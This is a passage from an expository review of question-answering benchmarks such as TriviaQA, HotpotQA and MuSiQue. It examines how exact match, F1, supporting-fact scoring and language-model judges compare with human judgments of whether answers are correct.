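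Free-text answers have no alias list. The Olympics question asks only for a year, so "1912" is a complete answer, but it scores 0 on exact match against the reference "In 1912, in Stockholm". It matches one of the reference's four words, which gives an F1 of 2/5, or 0.40. Another free-text question asks for the mission of a 1997 spaceflight, and its only reference is "The first space burial". A system that answers "to bury human ashes in space for the first time" gets 0 for exact match and 0.33 for F1. Questions about purposes and reasons most need several accepted wordings, but alias lists help only with names.

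Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much alias lists matter, using a system that had to find its own passages in Wikipedia. When they counted aliases as correct, its exact match on TriviaQA rose from 49.9 to 54.7. With similar lists for a version of SQuAD, the score rose only from 18.9 to 19.6. They found aliases for 88% of TriviaQA's answers but only 32% of SQuAD's. They left free-form answers to future work.

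The lists contain some strange entries. For the Ferrier question, "anti-cancer", "cancer therapy" and "financial toxicity" all count as exact matches, while "breast cancer", the disease she died of, does not. But systems rarely get credit for wrong answers this way. Si and colleagues checked 50 TriviaQA answers that were marked correct only because of an alias, and all 50 were right.

The lists also leave out some good answers. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 of their neural network's answers that had been marked wrong. Three were valid but missing from the list, and 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars", which gets an F1 of 0.67. In another three cases, the reference answer was wrong. The network's exact match was about 40. If the sample is typical, counting the valid answers would raise this to about 42, and also giving full credit to the partly right ones would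 raise it to about 49.

### Reasoning across sentences

TriviaQA is a harder reading test than SQuAD. Joshi and colleagues compared 100 questions with the Wikipedia text that answers them. In 69% of cases, the sentence with the answer had a different grammatical structure from the question, and in 41% the text used synonyms for the question's important words. A system that looks for a sentence resembling the question will therefore often fail. In 40% of cases, a reader had to combine information from several sentences, over three times the share in SQuAD.

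For example, one question is who starred in and directed the 1993 film *A Bronx Tale*. According to the text, Robert De Niro is about to direct a musical version on Broadway. The next sentence uses only "the actor" for the person who starred in and directed the film, so the reader has to work out that "the actor" is De Niro.

BiDAF, the neural network that Joshi and colleagues tested, had an exact match of 68 on SQuAD and 40 on TriviaQA. Some of the drop was due to the length of the documents, which the researchers cut to 800 words. Of the 100 errors they examined, 15 occurred because the cut had removed the answer, and 19 because the documents did not contain enough evidence. But 18 involved reasoning over several sentences, and 29 involved paraphrase.

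This reasoning identifies something from a description. A quiz question often states the interesting connection, such as a military campaign inspiring a film, and leaves the reader to supply only the name. To turn the Navarone question into an explanatory one, a quiz writer would have to name the film and ask how the campaign inspired it.

### TriviaQA without the documents

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) tested whether the language model T5 could answer TriviaQA's questions without the documents. The model was trained to answer from what it had learned in earlier training, a task the paper called closed-book question answering. On the official test set, exact match rose from 29.1 for a model with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 50.1 for one with 11 billion.

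Further training on filling in names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences raised the larger model's score to 60.5. This big gain from such narrow training is consistent with a benchmark whose answers are mostly names. Roberts and colleagues wrote that their tasks mainly measure "trivia"-style knowledge.

A model with no document to copy from can answer in any words, but TriviaQA still compares its answer with the same short references. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, show how much the result depends on the scoring. They tested two sizes of the language model Llama 3.1 without documents and asked for the exact answer with no explanation. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the references, and they also calculated exact match for the same answers, counting aliases as correct. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and WebQuestions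 consists of questions from Google's search suggestions.

| Question set | 8B model, judge (%) | 8B model, EM (%) | 70B model, judge (%) | 70B model, EM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.3 | 56.0 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| Natural Questions | 35.4 | 18.9 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| WebQuestions | 38.9 | 13.0 | 42.5 | 13.5 |

These figures exclude questions where the model was almost certain of the right opening. On the full TriviaQA set, the judge accepted 90.9% of the larger model's answers.

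The gap between the judge and exact match is about 10 points on TriviaQA, 17 to 19 on Natural Questions and 26 to 29 on WebQuestions. Sok and colleagues attribute the gap to correct answers with extra words, which exact match rejects. TriviaQA's long alias lists probably help keep its gap small. Si and colleagues counted 14 accepted answers per question with aliases in TriviaQA, compared with fewer than two in the official Natural Questions set. The datasets' questions also differ, so the alias lists may not be the only reason.

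The judge does not seem too lenient. One of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions on another question set and agreed with 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had rejected a correct answer.

The main experiment in *On the Tip of the Tongue* also depends on a fixed answer string. Sok and colleagues gave each model the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer and let it continue. In 13 of 16 models, this corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors on answers longer than one token. A model that can't recall a name may need only its beginning. The experiment would need a different design for explanations, since a good explanation can begin with almost any word.

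### Fact tests in 2026

Researchers still use TriviaQA to train search agents and to test whether models state facts correctly. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) measures factual accuracy by exact match on TriviaQA, citing the many questions in it that have a well-defined short answer. *CHORD* (2026) uses the questions and alias lists, without the documents, to test programs that detect false statements by language models.

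Some testers have relaxed the scoring. The evaluation toolkit described in EvalScope's *TriviaQA* supplies the Wikipedia documents and can accept any answer that contains a reference answer. This removes the penalty for extra words, but a simple inclusion check would also accept "tuberculosis, not cancer" as the cause of Ferrier's death.

Newer tests keep the short answers but usually have a language model grade them. One question in OpenAI's SimpleQA is what year the scientist Koichi Mizushima received the Kato Memorial Prize (the answer is 1999). AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

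*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests facts on which reputable sources disagree, and asks models to give all the values they can recall. Its judge compares meanings instead of exact words, and has instructions to identify which "slot" the answer should fill, such as a date of birth rather than a date of baptism. This handles differences in wording much better than an alias list, but it still tests recall of particular values.

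## HotpotQA: reasoning across documents, with marked evidence as the explanation

For *HOTPOTQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers mark the sentences that support each answer, which nobody had done for TriviaQA. The dataset has 112,779 questions, most of which were meant to need facts from two Wikipedia articles. A system has to return the supporting sentences along with its answer, and is scored on both. This is why Yang and colleagues call the dataset "explainable", and why it has a better claim to test explanation than SQuAD or TriviaQA.

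### Bridges and comparisons

If the opening paragraph of one Wikipedia article links to another article, the two are probably related, and someone can write a question that requires information from both. Yang and colleagues give the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to find out that this person is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity, and questions of this type are called bridge questions. They took the linked articles from hand-picked categories, because pages such as those about countries attract links from articles that have little to do with each other.

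About a quarter of the time, the workers instead saw paragraphs about two items from one of 42 lists of similar things and wrote a comparison question, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Some comparison questions have a yes/no answer, which can require a system to use both articles. For example, a system can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" using only the article on Iron Maiden, but it needs both articles to say whether the two bands are from the same country.

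The benchmark has two settings. In the ten-paragraph setting, the system receives the two paragraphs the question writer saw, called gold paragraphs, and eight distractors that a search program chose because they share words with the question. In the whole-Wikipedia setting, the system has to find the gold paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles. For the test sets, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that their own neural network had failed to answer with confidence.

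### Two steps to a band's name

One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The gold paragraphs have eight sentences in total.

1. The paragraph about Mother Love Bone (sentences 4 to 8) names Andrew Wood as the frontman and reports that he died days before the scheduled release of "Apple", the band's first album. The member is therefore Wood.
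2. The paragraph about the album *Return to Olympus* (sentences 1 to 3) attributes it to a band called Malfunkshun, whose lead singer was Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone". The answer is therefore "Malfunkshun".

This takes more work than most SQuAD questions, but the answer is one word. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 answers by type and found that 30% were people. Groups, places, artworks, events and other proper nouns brought the share of names to 68%. Another 9% were dates, 8% numbers and 6% yes or no, and the rest were common nouns and adjectives. Their breakdown has no category for clauses or verb phrases, unlike SQuAD's. A sample of 100 could easily miss a rare type, but reasons and procedures can't be common. This is probably partly because the questions were built from links between two named things, and the obvious question is about the name of one or a fact about it.

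### Supporting facts and joint F1

The supporting facts are the sentences that the question writer marked as necessary for the answer. For the Malfunkshun question, they are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Precision and recall work here as they do for answers, but count sentences instead of words. Joint F1 combines these with the precision and recall of the answer's words:

$$P = P_{\text{ans}} \times P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}} \times R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \text{joint } F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

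Suppose a system answers "the band Malfunkshun" and chooses sentences 1, 2 and 5. After normalisation removes "the", one of the answer's two remaining words is in the reference, so its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. Two of the three chosen sentences are among the five that the writer marked, so sentence precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.50. Multiplying the two precisions gives a joint precision of 1/3, and multiplying the two recalls gives a joint recall of 2/5, so joint F1 is 4/11, or 0.36. Joint F1 is 0 if either the answer or the choice of sentences is completely wrong.

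The neural network that Yang and colleagues built as a baseline had these scores on the test sets:

| Setting | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| Whole Wikipedia | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 |

On a sample of 1,000 questions, the original question writers had an answer F1 of 91.40 and a joint F1 of 82.55 against other workers. But the answer and the list of evidence sentences both matched exactly for only 52.3% of the questions. Yang and colleagues note that workers agreed less about the evidence than about the answers, and suggest that choosing evidence may be more subjective. Another reader might therefore reasonably mark different sentences.

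### Evidence for an answer and the cause of an event

Supporting facts let someone who doubts that the band was Malfunkshun check five sentences instead of reading two articles. A system that guesses the right name but points to irrelevant sentences also loses marks, a penalty that SQuAD and TriviaQA do not have.

However, people use "why" to ask for either evidence or a cause. "Why do you think it was Malfunkshun?" asks for evidence for an answer, while "Why did Mother Love Bone never become famous?" asks for a cause. Good evidence for something need not be its cause. For example, a falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm but doesn't cause one.

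HotpotQA scores only the evidence. The Mother Love Bone paragraph does contain a causal explanation: Wood's death ended the group's hopes of success. But the question writer marked this sentence only because it helps identify Wood, and the question could have used another identifying fact instead. A system can get full marks without detecting that his death had any effect on the band.

The format could do somewhat more than this, because marked sentences needn't be next to each other. In SQuAD's precipitation passage, they could cover both "gravity" and the merging of droplets and skip the list in between, but they still wouldn't state how the two facts fit together. Hardly any of HotpotQA's questions begin with "why", so the benchmark rarely uses supporting facts this way.

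### Did the questions need two steps?

Even as a test of connecting facts, HotpotQA turned out to be easier than it looked. Three teams investigated this in 2019.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model, to process each of the ten paragraphs separately, then gave the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. Its F1 was 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best published system at the time.

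One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve. Min and colleagues also cut every question to five words, starting with the question word, so this one became "What is the former name". The system still had an F1 of 52.13 on these shortened questions.

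People could take the same shortcut. Graduate students had an F1 of 87.37 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs. Another group, who didn't see one of the two gold paragraphs, had 82.06. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question required | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Both steps | 27 |
| One step, because the distractors were too weak | 35 |
| One step, because part of the question was redundant | 26 |
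| One step, because the question had only one | 8 |
| Unclear, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) says that nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions need only one step. That figure seems to be the sum of the 35% and 26% in this table, which covers only bridge questions. Comparison questions were a better test of multi-step reasoning. On those that clearly needed both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the one-paragraph system did little better than chance. The 35% of bridge questions with weak distractors might also need both steps when a system has to search all of Wikipedia, which describes many other animals.

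Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, used even smaller pieces of text. Their models scored each sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. The better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA's questions, where random choice succeeded on 5.4%, and on 88.0% of SQuAD's. HotpotQA was therefore much harder than SQuAD for a system that reads one sentence at a time, though picking the right sentence is easier than giving the exact answer.

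Chen and Durrett also found evidence in favor of spans. When they turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options, a model that saw only the question and the options was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that also read the paragraphs. They had picked the wrong options at random, and better ones would have made guessing harder. But a system that must choose among all the spans in ten paragraphs gets much less help from the format.

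These results show what a system could get away with, but not what ordinary systems were doing. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this by adding decoys. One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by a body called the IFFHS. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and a reader can find it by looking for the vote without working out who the father is. Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts like this in 26 of 50 bridge questions. They made a decoy in three steps:

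1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Replace the answer with a similar one, here "World's Best Defender".
3. Replace the names that connect the paragraph to the other gold paragraph, so that the new answer is wrong.

Adding decoy paragraphs lowered a standard system's exact match from 42.32 to 26.67. When the same system was also trained to find the supporting facts, its score fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00. This training seems to have made the system check more of the question, which is a benefit of HotpotQA's design.

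In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model could also find the evidence without connecting it. They ran a model twice on each question, leaving out a different gold paragraph each time, then kept the more confident answer and merged the two lists of evidence. If the result was right, the model had not needed to see the two paragraphs together.

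In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model can find the only sentence about the start of the Cold War and, separately, the only one that dates a country's independence. It then has the right answer, India, and both supporting facts without having checked that the years match.

A model trained for this divided test had an F1 of up to 91.2 for choosing the right paragraphs and 75.7 for choosing the right sentences. Trivedi and colleagues also estimated that connecting facts accounted for only 17.5 points of the 71.9 answer F1 of a standard model, XLNet. This may be an underestimate, because a model that has already learned when the Cold War started can make the connection without the paragraph. Still, a complete list of supporting facts is weak evidence that a system reasoned from one to the next.

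### Evidence that doesn't help the reader

Joint F1 might also be a poor measure of whether the evidence helps the reader. If a system answers "Malfunkshun" and gives sentences 4, 6 and 7 as its evidence, its joint F1 is 0.75. But those sentences describe Mother Love Bone and Wood's death without mentioning Malfunkshun, so the reader can't check the answer. If the system gives the same answer with sentences 1 and 2, its joint F1 is only 0.57. Yet the reader learns that Malfunkshun's lead singer later belonged to Mother Love Bone and died in 1990, which is nearly enough to confirm the answer.

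Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, found real cases of this. In the systems they examined, one part of the network chose the answer and another chose the evidence, and nothing forced them to agree. They also objected that joint F1 is 0 when a system answers wrongly but shows the user the sentence it misread, even though that evidence lets the user spot the mistake.

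They built two alternatives to an existing system. One could use only the sentences it had chosen as evidence when it picked an answer, and the other had a training penalty for answers and evidence that didn't go together. They also proposed two new measures. FARM removes the chosen sentences and checks whether the answer changes, as it should if the system was relying on them, and whether it stays the same when other sentences are removed instead. LocA checks whether the answer appears in the evidence. If $I$ of a system's $A$ answers are inside the evidence and $O$ are outside it, then

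$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A+O}.$$

Forty people then judged whether the answers to 25 questions were correct. Each person saw either one system's answers and evidence or the reference answers with the marked evidence.

| System | Joint F1 | LocA | Correct judgments by users | Wrong answers that users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 52.51 | 60.49 | baseline | baseline |
| Answers only from its evidence | 50.71 | 70.60 | +9.17% | −9.25% |
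| Penalty for mismatches | 49.66 | 67.92 | +10.79% | −6.43% |

Joint F1 ranks the three systems in the reverse order of how well users judged their answers. LocA ranks them correctly by how often users accepted a wrong answer. But with only three systems, two unrelated rankings have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exactly reversed, so the study is only weak evidence that LocA is better. The case against joint F1 doesn't depend on this study, because the Malfunkshun example follows from the formula.

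Schuff and colleagues also had users judge whether answers were right, which is what evidence is for. They did not examine whether users understood why an event had happened.

### MuSiQue and HotpotQA in 2026

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a dataset of about 25,000 questions meant to rule out shortcuts. They joined simple questions from SQuAD and other datasets into chains of two to four steps. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" leads from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. To test a link, they deleted the connecting name from the later question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer it. A system that could read only one paragraph scored an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue.

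The answers stayed short. To answer one four-step question, a reader must identify the woman who brought the Louis XVI style to court, her mother, and the city where her mother died, Vienna, then find when Napoleon occupied it. The answer is "1805". A history teacher would more likely ask why he occupied it. MuSiQue requires each connecting answer to be a name, so a reason can't be a middle step. The last question in a chain could ask for a reason, but the answer to each of the six sample questions in the paper is a person, a currency, a date or a number.

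Both datasets are still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scores MuSiQue answers by exact match, accepting aliases. *MARCH* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by language models, uses HotpotQA and describes its answers as short and "factoid-style". *GRASP* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly see HotpotQA as nearly solved, partly because of the shortcuts and partly because language models have memorized many of the answers. Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on HotpotQA without any documents, but much worse on MuSiQue.

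*KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Without any documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an answer F1 of 50.53 on 500 HotpotQA questions. The paper's system, which searches the documents and a network of facts taken from them, raised this to 80.21. On the yes/no questions, GPT-4o scored 96 with or without the system.

Verma and colleagues present their system as explainable because it can show which facts led to an answer. They illustrate this with a worked example, but the only score they report is F1 on the answers, so HotpotQA's supporting facts don't affect the result. One of the older methods they tested scored 0 on the yes/no questions with two different models, because the models wrote long answers that didn't contain the word "yes" or "no". Under that scoring, a system asked whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country scores 0 for replying that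 Iron Maiden are British and AC/DC are Australian, although this is correct and gives the reason.

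## What people found when they checked the scores by hand

The correct reply about Iron Maiden and AC/DC scores 0 because a program grades it by comparing strings. Such cases would matter little if they were rare or if they lowered every system's score by the same amount. Several teams have had people read the answers to check whether either is true.

### Answers at least as good as the reference

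Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected answers that several systems gave to SQuAD questions. They set aside the answers that exactly matched a reference. Raters saw each of the others next to a reference answer, the question and the Wikipedia passage, and answered up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the system's answer completely different from the reference?
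2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it leave out important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

Raters stopped after a "yes" to either of the first two questions. A "yes" to the second meant the answer could replace the reference. Bulian and colleagues call this relation answer equivalence. The name is slightly misleading, because an answer also counts as equivalent if it is better than the reference.

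The raters gave 23,260 ratings and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, although every one of them scores 0 on exact match. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed in over 88% of cases.

One of the questions was "Why is Warsaw's flora very rich in species?" The reference answer is "location", which explains very little, since every city has a location. A system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". This answer identifies what is special about Warsaw's location, and SQuAD's format allows it because it is an unbroken run of words from the passage. But its exact match score is 0, and only one of its 13 words is in the reference, so its F1 is 2/14, or 0.14, which is the figure in the paper. SQuAD's own script would first delete "the" twice, giving 2/12, or 0.17.

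Another question is what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and a system answered "P is not equal to NP". This is a claim about a different pair of classes, so it doesn't answer the question. But it shares five of its six words with the reference, so its F1 is 10/12, or 0.83. That is five times the score of the good explanation of Warsaw's plants.

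The Warsaw answer scores low because F1 is symmetric. As with the monsoon trough, swapping the answer and the reference does not change the score. If the reference were the full phrase about floral regions and a system answered only "location", F1 would again be 0.17, even though this answer leaves out nearly everything useful. Raters who apply the second question should accept the long answer in place of the short one and reject the reverse, but F1 gives both cases the same score. Recall alone would give the fuller answer full marks, but it would also give full marks to a system that returned the whole paragraph.

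Two answers can also be equivalent for one question but not for another. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question is which teachers are retiring the most, but not if it is who is retiring. F1 is 0.8 in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the question.

### What partial credit means

Bulian and colleagues argue that an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as good as an F1 of 0.3, though they describe the evidence in two ways that don't quite agree. In their introduction, they say that the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar wherever F1 is above 0. In a later section, they say that almost all answers with an F1 above 0 were equivalent. On either description, once two answers share some words, a higher F1 adds little evidence that they are equivalent.

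Their search for the best cut-off supports a milder version of this claim. Counting every answer with an F1 above 0.5 as correct agrees with the raters about 76% of the time. The best cut-off on their training data was only 0.2, which raised agreement to about 83%. For judging these answers, F1 is therefore mostly useful for showing whether there is more than a trivial overlap. The Warsaw explanation, with an F1 of 0.17, would still be marked wrong at the lower cut-off.

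But when two answers share words, higher F1 scores do tend to go with closer matches in meaning. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, rated pairs of SQuAD's reference answers as dissimilar, roughly similar or equivalent. For the 376 pairs that shared at least one word, the correlation between F1 and the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for a human annotator. Another 566 pairs shared no words. F1 is always 0 for these, so it can't distinguish a pair like "UV" and "ultraviolet" from one like "power steering" and "air conditioning".

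Averages hide many errors on individual answers. Bulian and colleagues scored three systems on SQuAD's development set and used the human ratings to work out how many answers were correct.

| System | EM | F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Average F1 is only about two points too low, partly because undeserved credit for wrong answers such as "P is not equal to NP" offsets some of the credit that right answers lose. The average also depends on the number of references. With one per question instead of about three, F1 fell by over seven points for each system.

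Collecting ratings for every new system would be slow and expensive, so Bulian and colleagues trained a language model to predict them. Their scorer, BEM (short for BERT matching), takes the question, the reference and the system's answer as input, and it agreed with the raters about 90% of the time. But when Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) tested it on ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect, in *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)*, it agreed with people only 58% of the time. It often accepted answers that were close in topic but opposite in meaning, such as "less" for "more".

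### When systems write their own answers

The systems in the SQuAD study copied their answers from a passage. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) showed that automatic scoring can underrate a language model by much more when it answers in sentences, though newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested.

They took 301 random questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, the text-davinci-003 model from Goldberg's experiment, which answered without searching. One version was given only the question, and the other was first given 64 example questions with their reference answers. Two annotators checked every answer without knowing which system had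 produced it, using a search engine if they needed to. A third decided the 13.6% of cases where they disagreed.

| System | EM | F1 | BEM | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 73.1 |

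InstructGPT without examples in its prompt scored by far the lowest of the 12 systems on exact match, but people judged it as good as R2-D2, which came second on exact match. With examples, InstructGPT rose from eleventh place on exact match to first when people judged the answers. DPR, which copies its answers from Wikipedia, beat both versions of InstructGPT on exact match and F1, but people judged it the worst of the 12.

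Kamalloo and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1.

In the two InstructGPT rows, the 64 examples raised exact match by 21 points but the human score by only 4. The model could already answer most of the questions correctly, and the examples mainly seem to have taught it to phrase its answers like the references.

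People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half of these meant the same as a reference but used different words. About a fifth were for questions with several right answers, and another 15% were either more or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". In a tenth of cases, the answer contained the reference but was longer. For example, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets an F1 of 0.25 if the reference is "1995".

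Looser scoring methods also made mistakes. BEM rated InstructGPT higher without examples in the prompt than with them, while people rated it higher with them. People rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without examples, and 47 of those contained claims that the annotators couldn't attribute to any source. Of these 47, InstructGPT accepted 30 when it acted as the judge, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false, so a scorer that ignores the extra words will miss some of the errors.

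### Model judges on HotpotQA

Kamalloo and colleagues studied only fact questions, and noted that questions that require several reasoning steps or ask about causes needed the same kind of check. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HotpotQA and three other datasets whose answers are mostly short strings from a passage. Eight language models answered 4,193 questions. Three other models judged each answer correct or incorrect after reading the question, the passage and the reference answer.

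To test language models as judges, Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions and marked the answers by hand. They discarded 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which is a problem for any score that relies on references. On the 1,288 answers to the remaining 161 questions, the average correlation with the human marks was 0.17 for exact match and 0.36 for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85.

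Exact match can have a low correlation with human judgments because it misses many correct answers, even if it accepts no wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and exact match accepts a third of these answers and no wrong ones. The correlation is then only 0.22.

These misses affected some models far more than others. The results on HotpotQA include these five:

| Model | EM | F1 | Correct according to the Qwen judge |
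|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56.6 | 74.3 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0 | 71.2 | 92.8 |

The smaller Qwen model scored higher than the larger one on exact match, and Mixtral scored very low. When the judge scored the answers, the larger Qwen model was nine points ahead of the smaller one, and Mixtral was slightly ahead of the smaller one. The judge is itself a Qwen model, but a Llama judge ranked the three in the same order. Ho and colleagues also found little sign that models favored their own answers, except for a small effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

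Agreement between the Qwen judge and people depended on the type of answer. The correlation was 1.00 for dates (based on only 16 answers), 0.90 for numbers, 0.86 for names and 0.77 for places, but only 0.35 for jobs. Many people have several jobs, and a model may list too many or too few. For a question about the profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, the reference answer is "actor". A model listed five professions, including actor. The judge accepted this answer, but the human annotator didn't.

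Checking each item separately seems to work better for lists. In *ListQA* (2026), a model judge marked each item right or wrong, and a program calculated F1 from the marks. That F1 had a correlation of 0.965 with F1 based on human marks. An explanation is harder to divide this way because its parts have to connect.

One question in the study by Ho and colleagues is why the director of a certain film died, and the reference answer is "stroke". A model answered "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke", which the judge and the annotator both accepted. Exact match gives this answer 0 and F1 gives it 0.22. The judge's verdict is clearly fairer, but as with TriviaQA's question about Kathleen Ferrier, a system only has to name the cause of death.

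### How far to trust the judges

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that model judges are less dependable than a correlation of 0.85 implies. The researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones of the same type, such as another person's name, and asked 13 models to mark answers strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best judge in the previous study, fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and the newer GPT-5 only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The weaker judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference because it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

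This test is artificial, and a judge that overrules a bad reference may give a fairer mark. But the score then depends on which answer the judge treats as correct. Removing the reference makes this worse. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers. It also reports that judges with only a reference give low marks to correct answers that the reference omits. In Hanson's example of the road accident, a judge whose only reference is "multiple haemorrhage" could justifiably reject the planner's answer about the shrubbery.

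Few researchers check automatic scores against human judgements. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on how well language models can signal that they are uncertain. Measuring this requires knowing which answers are right. In 61 of the papers a program or model marked the answers, and only 14 of those 61 compared its marks with human ones. Ilia and Aziz also had people mark answers to 100 TriviaQA questions, then grouped scoring methods by how well they reproduced the human marks. For the model they examined in most detail, exact match was in the worst group, F1 with a cut-off of 0.2 was in the middle group, and both models used as judges were in the best.

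### What the scores reward

The references in a span benchmark come from its passages, so a system that copies a passage's words has a good chance of sharing some with the reference. A system that rewords the same idea loses credit for every word it changes, which is how the paraphrase about Tesla's papers scored zero. Rewarding copying is especially bad when the answer is an explanation. Teachers ask students to explain things in their own words because repeating the textbook is weak evidence that they understand it.

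Shorter answers also tend to get higher scores, sometimes much higher. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on questions about long conversations, changing only the answering instructions. Average F1 was 18.7 with one set of instructions, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a third that called for terse answers. The paper attributes the entire 34-point gain, which would normally look like a major advance, to the length of the answers.

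Even a short, copied answer loses marks if it starts or stops in a different place from the reference. Farea and Emmert-Streib (2024), in *Experimental Design of Extractive Question-Answering Systems*, quote a SQuAD question about what people commonly measure to determine the complexity of a computational problem. Two annotators highlighted "time", and a third highlighted "how much time the best algorithm requires to solve the problem". A system that selects "time the best algorithm requires" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.62, because its answer is longer than one accepted answer and shorter than the other. Longer answers leave more room for such mismatches, and Farea and Emmert-Streib found that scores fell as answers got longer.

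### The case for exact match and F1

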